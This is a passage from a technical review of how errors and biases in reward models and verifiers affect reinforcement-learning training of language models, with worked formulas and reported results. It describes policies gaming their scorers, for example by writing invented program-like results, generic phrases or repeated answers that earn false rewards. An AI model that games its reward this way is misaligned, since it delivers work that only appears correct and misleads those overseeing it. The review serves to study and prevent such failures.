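|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
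| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains a certain word linked to code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from comparing answers within a group, and progress stalled. The polite word also stopped progress early, but the policy still did most of its arithmetic correctly after writing it. To include the word linked to code, the policy began to write program-like text followed by an invented result. Training rewarded this habit, and the policy lost its ability to do the arithmetic.

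Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. They trained OLMo3-7B with each of about 60 three-word phrases as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, because the policy found them quickly and they came with wrong answers. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded out during training and did little harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage stopped progress early.

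The initial false positive rate therefore poorly predicts the outcome of training. In one test, the researchers narrowed the range of accepted near misses to values on one side of the right answer. The checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the policies turned out worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. In another test, an instruction-tuned model never wrote the word linked to code during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect.

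A trigger also has to work reliably for a policy to exploit it. When the word linked to code earned a false reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it and learned almost normally. A useless answer containing the word then earns 0.5 on average, so a policy that can solve more than half of the problems gets more reward by solving them. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps.

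Occasional correct feedback can prevent much of the damage. Where progress had stalled, using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly restored it, but preventing collapse required using the checker on half the steps. The policies usually kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Collapses against real judges

Training has led policies to exploit such errors in real judges without any help from researchers. Gupta and Joshi describe one case in which the judge tended to accept generic phrases that often introduce a line of reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of such a phrase. In another case, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers, and the behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance can determine whether a policy finds an output that the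 judge wrongly accepts.

When researchers gave a judge eight artificial biases, policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. A short training run can therefore miss a weakness that a longer one would expose.

Process reward models are vulnerable too. The survey reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 71.11% to 31.16% on grade-school mathematics when a process reward model scored its answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* gives the same 31.16% for a policy of that size trained against Qwen-PRM-7B, so both papers are probably describing the same run. Retraining the reward model to make fewer false positives raised the result to 42.53%. If the policy did start at 71.11%, training still made it much worse, even with the improved reward model.

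Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. A judge with 30 billion parameters brought the policy to a final reward of 0.869, close to the 0.884 of the clean runs. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 at step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct test results, but the smaller judge's acceptances were less often correct. Each judge was used in only one run and scored a different policy's programs, so the comparison can't isolate false positives as the cause.

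Rewarding correct verdicts can also reinforce bad behaviour. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge mathematical proofs and rewarded them for correct final verdicts. With two possible verdicts, guessing is right about half the time, so some repetitive or garbled assessments earned a reward. Once such assessments became visible, the model often degraded severely within 5 to 10 training steps unless the researchers filtered them out.

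By contrast, some natural false positives did little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used the original unit tests for MBPP, which accept many faulty programs. The loose tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. They conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. They also note that the theoretical analysis of random errors has not been extended to errors that depend on the answer.

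### Whether false positives do more harm than false negatives

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that false positives mislead a policy while false negatives mainly slow it down. Its theorem supports this for best-of-N selection when only one kind of error occurs. For reinforcement learning, the paper relies on the exponential reward factor in the solution of the KL-penalised objective. That argument is weaker because scoring a good answer one point too low changes its probability relative to a bad answer exactly as much as scoring the bad one one point too high.

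In their code experiment, Rad and colleagues compare the two kinds of random error at the same J of 0.3. The policy gained 3.2 points when all errors were false negatives and 1.8 when all were false positives. They say this agrees with their theory of the last stage of training, but that theory predicts the opposite. In the theory, the share of bad answers shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives and only $1/t$ with them, where $t$ is the number of training steps.

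The formula for the advantage gap explains the result better. When only 12.8% of answers are good, as at the start of the experiment, the gap between good and bad answers in large groups is 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only. In the experiment's groups of eight, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60, because a scorer with many false negatives often rejects the whole group. The order reverses once more than half of the answers are good. At equal J, random false positives should therefore do more harm than random false negatives when the policy is usually wrong, and less when it is usually right.

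The arithmetic experiments gave mixed results at a J of 0.5. Qwen3-1.7B scored about two points lower with random false positives than with random false negatives, while OLMo3-7B scored more than seven points higher. Both models started with about a fifth of their answers correct and ended with most correct, so each run included a period of mostly wrong answers and a period of mostly correct ones.

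Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their design could not have detected a difference. For each group, they decided once whether to reverse the rewards of all correct answers and once whether to reverse those of all wrong answers. If only one reversal happens, every answer gets the same reward and the group teaches nothing. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. With false negative rate $b$ and false positive rate $a$, the advantages are

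- correct with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$,
- reversed with probability $ab$,
- zero with probability $a+b-2ab$.

Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes none of these probabilities, so a 70% false positive rate with no false negatives has the same effect as a 70% false negative rate with no false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to put precision first, making sure that accepted answers are good even if that means rejecting more good ones. However, the paper's current text says that its runs don't establish this preference.

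False positives are a much greater concern when the policy can influence the errors, because training moves it towards answers that the scorer wrongly accepts and away from those it wrongly rejects. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case of false negatives with a checker that rejected every answer in English. The checker rejected almost all correct answers at first, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can adapt this way only if the scorer accepts the same answer in another form. If the scorer rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, the policy gets no signal from them and cannot learn to solve them.

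## Rebalancing the training data and the loss

If a reward model is lenient because most of its training labels were positive, a developer can drop some of the positive examples or give the negative ones more weight in the loss. For a flexible model with plenty of data, either change has the same effect as raising the threshold for acceptance. Any further gain depends on the model being less flexible or the data more limited than that.

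### Subsampling, class weights and importance weights

Subsampling discards random examples of the more common class until the classes have the desired proportions. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are positive, so an even split would require discarding 63% of the positive steps, or 46% of the whole dataset.

Class weighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a number that depends on its label. In PRM800K, where negative steps are rarer, giving each positive step 0.37 times the weight of a negative one balances the classes. However, a step wrongly labeled negative then does more damage, because it counts 2.7 times as much as a step labeled positive.

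Importance weights are the general form. They multiply each example's loss by how common such examples are in the data the model will score, relative to the training data. If the two differ only in the share of good examples, which is $\pi$ in training and $\pi'$ in use, the weights for good and bad examples are

$$w_1 = \frac{\pi'}{\pi}, \qquad w_0 = \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}$$

For a model trained on PRM800K that will score a policy with 40% good steps, the weights are 0.55 for good steps and 2.23 for bad steps. An even split is the right target only when half of the policy's steps are good.

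### What the weights do to the scores

As before, let $q$ be the share of positive labels among steps that look the same to the model. With class weights, the average loss on these steps is

$$-\left[\,w_1\,q\log p + w_0\,(1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p/(1-p) = w_1 q/(w_0(1-q))$. Taking logarithms,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{w_1}{w_0}$$

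The weights add the same constant to every step's log-odds, so they can't change which of two steps scores higher. When PRM800K is weighted to an even split, the constant is $\log 0.37 = -1.00$, which cancels the base-rate term derived earlier. At a threshold of 0.5, the rebalanced model accepts the same steps that the original model accepts at 0.73, so a developer could get the same verdicts without retraining.

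Class weights chosen for a policy whose steps are 40% good shift the log-odds by a constant −1.41, which is the full correction for that policy. An even split between good and bad steps would leave its log-odds 0.41 too high. Subsampling to match the class weights has the same effect on the log-odds, as does applying the weights to a squared-error loss.

The order of the scores does not change, so best-of-N sampling picks the same winner. GRPO's advantages also stay the same if the reward is the log-odds. If the reward is the probability $p$, they can change a little, because a constant shift in log-odds moves probabilities near 0.5 more than those near 0 or 1.

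### Where finite models can gain

The derivation assumes that the model can output the right probability for every kind of step. A small network will make errors on some steps, and the weights influence which ones. Suppose a subtle mistake occurs in 1% of the training steps. Learning to recognise it lowers the loss mainly on that 1%, so a small network may learn something else instead. With a higher weight on bad steps, recognising the mistake lowers the loss more, but the network may get worse at distinguishing among good steps.

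Balancing the data can help for a similar reason when training time is limited. A model can learn the base rate quickly, because one change to its output lowers the loss on most examples at once. If the data are balanced from the start, more of a short run can go towards learning to tell good steps from bad.

Label imbalance has the largest effect when a model learns to give verdicts by reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct verdicts trains the model to choose the likelier label, even when the difference is small. If one label is common enough, a weak verifier gets the most reward by always giving that label. Adjusting the decision threshold afterwards can't fix this, because the verdicts then contain no information about quality.

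### Verifiers trained mostly on wrong answers

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, observed this collapse with the classes reversed. They trained a language model to write a critique of a mathematics solution and end with "True" or "False", and rewarded it for correct verdicts. About 75% of the solutions were wrong, and the model soon called almost every solution false. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

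When 75% of the solutions are incorrect, a verifier that always answers "False" earns an average reward of 0.75, while one that judges 65% of each kind of solution correctly earns 0.65. The reward therefore favours rejecting everything. On balanced data, always answering "False" earns only 0.50. Once every critique in a group gives the same verdict, GRPO provides no learning signal. If 75% of the solutions were correct, the reward would favour accepting everything, although the researchers did not test this.

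In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a milder imbalance also did harm. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems and to judge its own solutions, most of which were wrong. The table compares three ways of choosing and rewarding the judging examples. The judging test used one right and one wrong solution to each problem.

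| Training examples for judging | Correct verdicts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random solutions, reweighted rewards | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| One right and one wrong solution per problem | 78.6% | 59.3% |

The reweighted reward is $0.35/m$ for accepting a correct solution and $0.35/(1-m)$ for rejecting an incorrect one, where $m$ is the share of solutions that are correct. If $m$ is 0.3, the two rewards are 1.17 and 0.50. Accepting then has the higher expected reward whenever a solution's chance of being correct exceeds 30%, compared with 50% under equal rewards. Reweighting therefore moves the threshold to $m$, which suits a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

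Choosing one right and one wrong solution per problem balances the labels, but it also stops the model from doing well by recognising hard problems and rejecting every solution to them. It drops problems that the model always or never solves, and it matches how the researchers built the test. Any of these three side effects could explain the last 1.2 points.

The same team also deliberately changed the threshold by using unequal rewards. When the reward was 0.8 for a correct rejection and 0.6 for a correct acceptance, a larger share of the accepted solutions were correct, but the model accepted fewer of the correct solutions. Swapping the rewards had the opposite effect. The derivation predicts this trade-off.

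The data can also become unbalanced during training if the verifier writes its own examples. When the team trained the model only to judge solutions, using ones it generated during training, it appeared to learn to write wrong solutions and mark them all as wrong. Training on a fixed set of solutions worked much better. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, also balanced their reinforcement-learning data to stop a verifier of scientific answers from relying on the more common label, but they did not test the effect of balancing separately.

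### Class weights in LaSeR

*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used class weights while training policies to score their own solutions. The score is a rescaled version of the log-probability that the policy gives to an otherwise unused token after the solution ends. A squared-error loss pushes the score towards 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, and a score above 0.5 counts as acceptance.

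The balance between right and wrong solutions changes as the policy improves, so LaSeR recalculates the weights at every update. With $N_c$ right and $N_i$ wrong solutions in the batch, they are

$$w_c = \frac{N_c+N_i}{2N_c}, \qquad w_i = \frac{N_c+N_i}{2N_i}$$

If 768 solutions are right and 256 are wrong, each right one has a weight of 0.67 and each wrong one a weight of 2, so each class has a total weight of 512.

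In a comparison on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the weights made self-verification more balanced between right and wrong solutions, while problem-solving accuracy stayed high. The researchers give training curves for this comparison but no final figures.

LaSeR measures self-verification by the harmonic mean of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones. Changing the threshold alone can raise this score. For the student-feedback judge described earlier, the harmonic mean is 40%, and the stricter threshold calculated there would raise it to about 70% without improving separation. LaSeR's result is therefore good evidence that class weights correct a skew, but weak evidence that they improve the ranking of solutions.

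### A balanced dataset that did not help

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested balancing on a reward model that judges whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy. They used a language model to extract principles and yes-or-no labels from written human feedback. After they removed partly satisfied principles, 64.6% of the labels were "yes". This skew adds $\log(0.646/0.354) = 0.60$ to the log-odds of "yes". The researchers later kept only principles on which the annotators agreed, which may have changed the share.

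Discarding random examples of the more common label within each principle balanced the data and left about 16,000 of the 33,000 examples. With the balanced data, the reward model's score fell from 83.6 to 81.5 on RM-Bench and stayed at 76.3 on JudgeBench, both of which are benchmarks of answer pairs.

According to the derivation, balancing should not help here. Both benchmarks test whether the better of two answers gets the higher score. The model judges both answers by the same principle, so a base-rate offset cancels, and subsampling could only remove useful data.

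That loss of data could explain the fall on RM-Bench. When the researchers instead applied a stricter test of annotator agreement, which shrank the dataset to 11,000 examples, the scores were 81.9 and 73.7. But more data did not always help. A looser test left 95,000 examples and gave scores of 82.8 and 72.3. Class weights would have balanced the labels without discarding any examples, but the researchers did not try them.

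Wang and colleagues argue that a moderate skew should do little harm in training either. Their reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

which is approximately the log-odds of "yes". They expect the skew to shift this reward by a roughly constant amount, except when the imbalance is severe, and GRPO then cancels most of the shift. For a model that has learned the label probabilities exactly, the argument is stronger than they make it. The shift in log-odds is exactly constant for each principle, however large the imbalance, and every answer in a GRPO group faces the same principle.

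Real models can depart from this. When "yes" or "no" was not among the 20 most likely tokens, the researchers set the reward to −50, which does not change with the offset. The skew would also still affect which answers a developer accepted if the rule were to accept every answer with a reward above zero.

### Importance weights for feedback from different prompts

Class weights correct an imbalance that is the same across all prompts, but in user feedback the imbalance often varies by type of prompt, as it does in Meta's thumbs-up data.

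Binary Classifier Optimization, a 2024 method by Seungjae Jung and colleagues, corrects for this while training a policy directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. It leaves the thumbs-up examples unweighted and multiplies the loss on each thumbs-down example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{up}}(x)}{p_{\text{down}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{up}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{down}}(x)$ measure how common prompts like $x$ are in each set. A separate classifier estimates their ratio by predicting, from the prompt alone, which set it came from. Weighting each thumbs-down example by the classifier's odds of "thumbs-up" gives the thumbs-down examples the same mix of prompts as the thumbs-up ones. As a separate correction, the method also shifts its rewards by an offset.

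In the earlier example, one kind of conversation had nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down and another had equal numbers. With reweighting, a thumbs-down in the first kind counts nine times as much as one in the second, so an answer with no distinguishing features gets the same score in both. Without it, that answer would have scored 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

The weights remove an offset that varies by prompt, but in the ideal case they don't change the order of two answers to the same prompt. They also remove real differences in quality between kinds of prompt. This does no harm when the scores are only used to compare answers to one prompt, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know where the chatbot performs badly. The estimates are least reliable where thumbs-down examples are rare, because those few examples get very large weights.

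### How PRISM replaces labels with comparisons

PRISM, proposed in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, changes the loss so that the process reward model learns to score a good step above a bad one at the same position, rather than to classify each step as good or bad.

The researchers first build matched pairs from PRM800K, which contains alternative next steps for the same partial solution. Each pair has one better and one worse step after the same problem and the same earlier steps. This gives about 26,000 pairs. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two scores, each between 0 and 1, the loss is

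$$-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

Suppose the good step scores 0.85 and the bad one 0.80. Cross-entropy would push the bad step hard towards 0, even if it shares most of its reasoning with the good one. The pairwise loss depends only on the 0.05 gap between the two scores.

The next stage adds harder negatives without new human labels. For each point in a solution, the researchers take a later step from the same solution and treat it as a wrong next step. For instance, the final root of a quadratic equation may be correct, but it is not a valid next step before the simplification that leads to it. These additions bring the total to about 220,000 pairs.

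The last stage is a curriculum, which orders the pairs from easy to hard. The starting model scores both steps in each pair, and the researchers discard pairs in which the bad step scores higher. They regard these pairs as too difficult to learn from reliably, although they include the clearest cases of overcrediting. They then train on pairs with score gaps of 0.5 to 1, followed by 0.3 to 0.5, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2. After this selection, 12,000 of the original pairs remain, or 132,000 with the added negatives.

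### A stricter threshold or better separation

The ablation starts from Qwen-PRM-7B and measures error rates on PRMBench. The last two columns follow from the published true and false positive rates, under the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal variance.

| Training | Bad steps accepted | Good steps rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 69.3% | 4.3% | 1.18 | −1.09 |
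| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 1.15 | −0.86 |
| Pairwise loss and curriculum, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% | 1.19 | −0.86 |
| Old loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 1.13 | −0.99 |
| Full PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% | 1.21 | −0.53 |

The full method accepts far fewer bad steps, but it rejects about three times as many good ones. Its $d'$, which measures how well it separates good steps from bad, barely changes, while its criterion $c$ moves about halfway to neutral. If the normal model is right, raising the baseline's threshold until it rejected 12.7% of good steps would make it accept about 49% of bad steps, compared with 47.1% for PRISM.

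The paper also plots both error rates over a range of thresholds and reports a better trade-off for PRISM than for the baseline. Changing the threshold alone could not improve the trade-off, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the headline fall of 22 points greatly overstates it.

The most likely explanation for the stricter criterion is that scores are capped at 1. Qwen-PRM-7B already scores most good steps near 1, so training can widen the gap between good and bad steps mainly by lowering the scores of bad steps. The pairwise loss alone does not explain the stricter criterion, because it does not set the level of the scores.

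The row with the old loss also tests rebalancing, because every pair contributes one positive and one negative label. Balanced data cut the acceptance rate for bad steps by only 2.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning may have been too short for the scores to adjust fully to the new balance. In a separate comparison on identical data, the false positive rate was 67.3% with the old loss and 61.8% with the pairwise loss, again at a fixed threshold.

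The improvement on PRMBench is mostly in simplicity, the category that covers redundant and circular steps. The simplicity score rose from 52.1 to 59.7 by the last round of the curriculum, while the soundness score was 71.0 both before and after. This fits the training data, because the added negatives train the model to give low scores to steps that come too early, even when they are correct.

Results on other tests look more like the effect of a stricter threshold. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, PRISM found the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but cleared 72.6% of flawless ones, down from 85.5%, so the combined score fell from 66.7 to 64.8. When the researchers applied the recipe to ReasonEval-7B, its false positive rate fell from 78.8% to 61.7% over the curriculum, but its false negative rate rose from 4.2% to 13.6%. Its $d'$ ended at about 0.80, compared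 with 0.90 before any of this training.

*RLBFF* gives a further reason to doubt that pairwise training is always better. Wang and colleagues trained a model to give yes-or-no verdicts on helpfulness alone, and it scored 79.9 on RM-Bench and 71.4 on JudgeBench. A Bradley–Terry model trained on similar prompts and answers scored 78.5 and 68.9. The yes-or-no labels came only from cases where all three annotators agreed, which may account for the difference.

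### PRISM in search and policy training

PRISM's strongest results come from guided beam search, which scores partial solutions as the policy generates them and continues the most promising ones. The paper reports improvements over the baseline of up to 22% with guided search and up to 33% with best-of-N. A uniform offset doesn't change which partial solutions rank highest, so the guided-search gains suggest better ranking. Training on premature steps may help here, because the search has to choose the next step.

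However, both methods choose the final answer by the weighted vote described earlier, and a change in the overall level of the scores can alter the result of that vote. The tests were also small, with 100 problems from MATH-500 and one year's problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

The results were mixed in reinforcement learning, where the researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against each process reward model.

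| Test | Trained against Qwen-PRM-7B | Trained against PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.16% | 42.53% |
| MATH-500 | 14.20% | 15.80% |
| AMC | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| Minerva | 6.25% | 5.88% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.04% | 4.00% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |

GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, is the only test on which the gain amounts to many more problems solved. The AMC figures correspond to 3 and 8 correct answers out of 83. The paper reports only one result for each reward model, so the differences on the harder tests could be due to chance.

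## Subtracting an offset from the scores

A developer can make a lenient scorer stricter without retraining it by subtracting an offset from its scores. The simplest corrections subtract the same number from every score. More flexible ones subtract an amount that depends on a feature of the answer, such as its length, so they can change which answer scores highest.

### Replacing one base rate with another

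Prior correction, also called logit adjustment, removes the base rate that a model learned from its training labels and puts in the base rate of the data it will score. If $s$ is the log-odds of the model's score, $\pi$ the training base rate and $\pi'$ the new one, the corrected log-odds are

$$s' = s - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}$$

Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, derive the version for any number of classes from Bayes' rule.

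In the PRM800K example, a step with 2-to-1 evidence against it scored 0.58 because 73.1% of the training steps were good. Suppose half the steps in the new data are good. The correction subtracts 1.00 from the step's log-odds of 0.31 and adds nothing, which leaves −0.69. The score falls to 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 now rejects the step.

The training base rate comes from counting the training labels, but estimating the new base rate requires someone to label a sample of the policy's steps. If 80 out of 200 are good, the estimate is 40%. If the steps are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 0.28 in log-odds, which gives a range of 0.20 to 0.31 for the doubtful step's corrected score.

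Label counts can also differ from the base rates a model learned. Bhat and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on a few common classes and many rare ones, and found that the predictions leaned towards the common classes more than the counts implied. They estimated the learned base rates by averaging the model's own predicted probabilities over the training images. In a 100-class test where the most common class had 200 times as many images as the rarest, correcting with label counts raised accuracy from 43.4% to 48.7%, while correcting with their estimate instead raised it to 49.6%.

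A constant offset can over-correct when the labels change during training. In *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave image classifiers several candidate labels per picture, so the model had to identify the right one as it learned. When they corrected for the true class frequencies from the start, the classifier favoured rare classes, because its early predictions were less skewed than the data and the full offset was too large. Re-estimating the offset throughout training kept the predictions close to even across classes.

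Prior correction assumes that good steps look the same in both settings, that bad steps do too, and that only their proportions differ. This is plausible for a fixed set of answers from a similar model, but it fails for a policy in training, which learns to write whatever scores well. Suppose a confident closing sentence appears in 40% of good answers and 10% of bad ones in the training data. Its presence adds 1.39 to an answer's log-odds, and its absence subtracts 0.41. If the policy learns to write the sentence in 80% of both its good and its bad answers, the sentence is no longer evidence of quality. Answers with the sentence now score 1.39 too high and answers without it score 0.41 too low, so no single offset corrects both.

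Subtracting an offset and raising the decision threshold give the same verdicts, because $s-\delta$ is above zero exactly when $s$ is above $\delta$. Neither method changes the ranking of answers. For a policy with 40% good steps, $\delta$ is 1.41, which corresponds to accepting steps whose original score, expressed as a probability, is above 0.80. If wrongly accepting a step is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the threshold rises by a further $\log 3 = 1.10$. The advantage of subtracting an offset is that the average corrected score also estimates the share of good answers.

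### Centring pairwise scores

A Bradley–Terry model has no base rate to subtract, and its zero point is arbitrary. Developers can set the zero point by centring the scores, which means scoring a set of reference answers and subtracting their mean from every later score. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Before reinforcement learning, it shifted the reward model's scores so that demonstrations written by human labelers averaged zero.

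Zero then means "as good as the average demonstration", so centring does not make it a suitable fixed score for cut-off answers.

A developer can also hold the level steady while the reward model trains, by adding a small penalty to the pairwise loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l) + \eta\,(r_w+r_l)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is a small constant. The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the second only on their sum. The penalty therefore opposes the upward drift that Wang, Zheng and colleagues observed, without directly narrowing the gap between the answers. Penalising each score separately would do both, because

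$$r_w^2+r_l^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_w+r_l)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(r_w-r_l)^2$$

Either penalty pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. When both answers to a prompt are excellent, the worse one still tends to get a negative score, so the sign of a score does not show whether an answer is acceptable.

Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains a policy on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, uses an offset inside its loss. The reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that its cross-entropy loss is always larger than the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers. Lowering the first loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the second. How tight that limit is depends on the term

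$$e^{-(r_w-\delta)} + e^{\,r_l-\delta}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of a liked and a disliked answer and $\delta$ is the offset subtracted from both. The term is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. If they are 3 and 1, it is 2.77 without an offset and 0.74 with an offset of 2.

Real feedback rarely comes in pairs, so Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ midway between the mean reward of thumbs-up answers and the mean reward of thumbs-down answers, and update it as a moving average. This midpoint does not depend on how many labels of each kind there are. If thumbs-up answers averaged 3, thumbs-down answers averaged 1, and there were nine times as many thumbs-up answers, the overall mean would be 2.8, but the midpoint would be 2.

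Unlike an offset subtracted from finished scores, this offset changes the policy, because it determines which answers still have a large effect on the loss. In tests with two datasets and two base models, judged by GPT-4, the offset improved the policy in all four combinations and outperformed DPO in two.

### Subtracting the effect of length

A uniform offset can't correct a preference for long answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats each score as the sum of an answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on a feature such as its length. The method estimates the bonus as the average score of answers of similar length, then subtracts it. A more robust version replaces the average with a local regression, which gives more weight to answers of nearly the same length and less to outliers.

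The method needs only a batch of scored answers, with no human labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. But scores alone can't show how much of a long answer's higher score is deserved, so the method assumes that long answers are no better on average than short ones. Where that is false, it removes score differences that reflect real quality along with the bias.

One variant of the method subtracts a fixed penalty per character before running the regression. It raised average accuracy across 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. It was less successful on AlpacaEval, which ranks chatbots by their answers to a set of instructions. Huang and colleagues measured how much a chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval changed when they told it to be brief or detailed. For seven of eight reward models, the win rate changed more with the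 variant than with the regression alone.

The corrected scores also produced better policies when Huang and colleagues used them to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. Win rates adjusted for length were about 9.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and 7 points higher for Gemma 2 9B than with uncorrected scores.

The regression pools answers to many prompts, whereas best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. This is probably because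 some prompts call for longer answers than others, so the regression mixes differences between prompts with the effect of length itself.

Lamparth and colleagues then used the corrected scores for best-of-N selection. Win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case.

### A policy that exploited the remaining bias

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, using a partly corrected score as the reward. The score was the prediction of a trained, frozen critic, a network that some reinforcement-learning methods use to predict whether an unfinished answer will turn out correct. A random correct answer outscored a random incorrect one 96% of the time. But among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to get lower scores, with a correlation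 of −0.43.

When the raw score was the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score rose, and the gap between it and the policy's true accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.70. Meanwhile, accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points, and by step 230 the drop was 32 points. This run used an earlier policy and critic, but the later pair behaved the same way, with answers 35% shorter after 87 steps.

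The assumption behind the post-hoc method would have been false here, because accuracy was 92% among the shortest tenth of the answers and 14% among those that reached the length limit. Long answers therefore deserved much of their lower score. To isolate the bias, Li and colleagues sorted 512 answers with known outcomes into ten groups by length. In each group, they measured how far above or below the average for all correct answers the correct ones scored, and did the same for the incorrect ones. They used the mean of the two differences as the offset for that length.

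Using the same offset for correct and incorrect answers can't completely remove the length trend from both. After the correction, longer correct answers still scored lower than shorter ones (correlation −0.26), but longer incorrect answers now scored higher (+0.22).

The table shows four runs that applied similar corrections for length at different strengths. Strength is the spread of the offset among eight answers to one problem, as a share of the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. The policy started at 21.2% accuracy on AIME 2026.

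| Strength of correction | Steps | Change in answer length | Highest AIME accuracy | Final AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy shortened its answers without a correction and lengthened them with a strong one. The strongest correction gave the highest peak accuracy, above the 25.0% that a policy trained on verified answers reached, but also the lowest final accuracy. By step 250 of that run, the average response contained its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start.

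Li and colleagues stopped the drift with a threshold, giving a reward of 1 to corrected scores above 0.5215 and 0 to the rest. At this threshold, the share of the 512 answers that were accepted equaled the share that were correct. A higher score above the threshold earns no extra reward, so the policy gains little by changing its answer length further. In three runs of at least 310 steps, answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value. One of these policies averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks after 300 steps, compared with 41.8% for training on verified answers and 40.0% at the start. The length offset was still necessary, because with a threshold alone, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

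The reward still became more lenient over time. At first the share of accepted answers was 0.5 to 1 point above the true accuracy, and by step 300 it was 4.5 to 5.4 points above. The critic ranked answers as well as before, so the problem was an outdated threshold and not a loss of separation. A threshold may not suit a later version of the same critic either. Between steps 200 and 300 of the critic's own training, its ranking improved slightly, but its best threshold jumped from 0.46 to 1.08. (The raw output can exceed 1.)

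### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

A prompted judge has no known training base rate, so a developer has to fit its offset to labeled answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this for a 26-billion-parameter judge that their company, FuturixAI, had built. The judge outputs a probability $p$ that the final answer is correct, and the reward is

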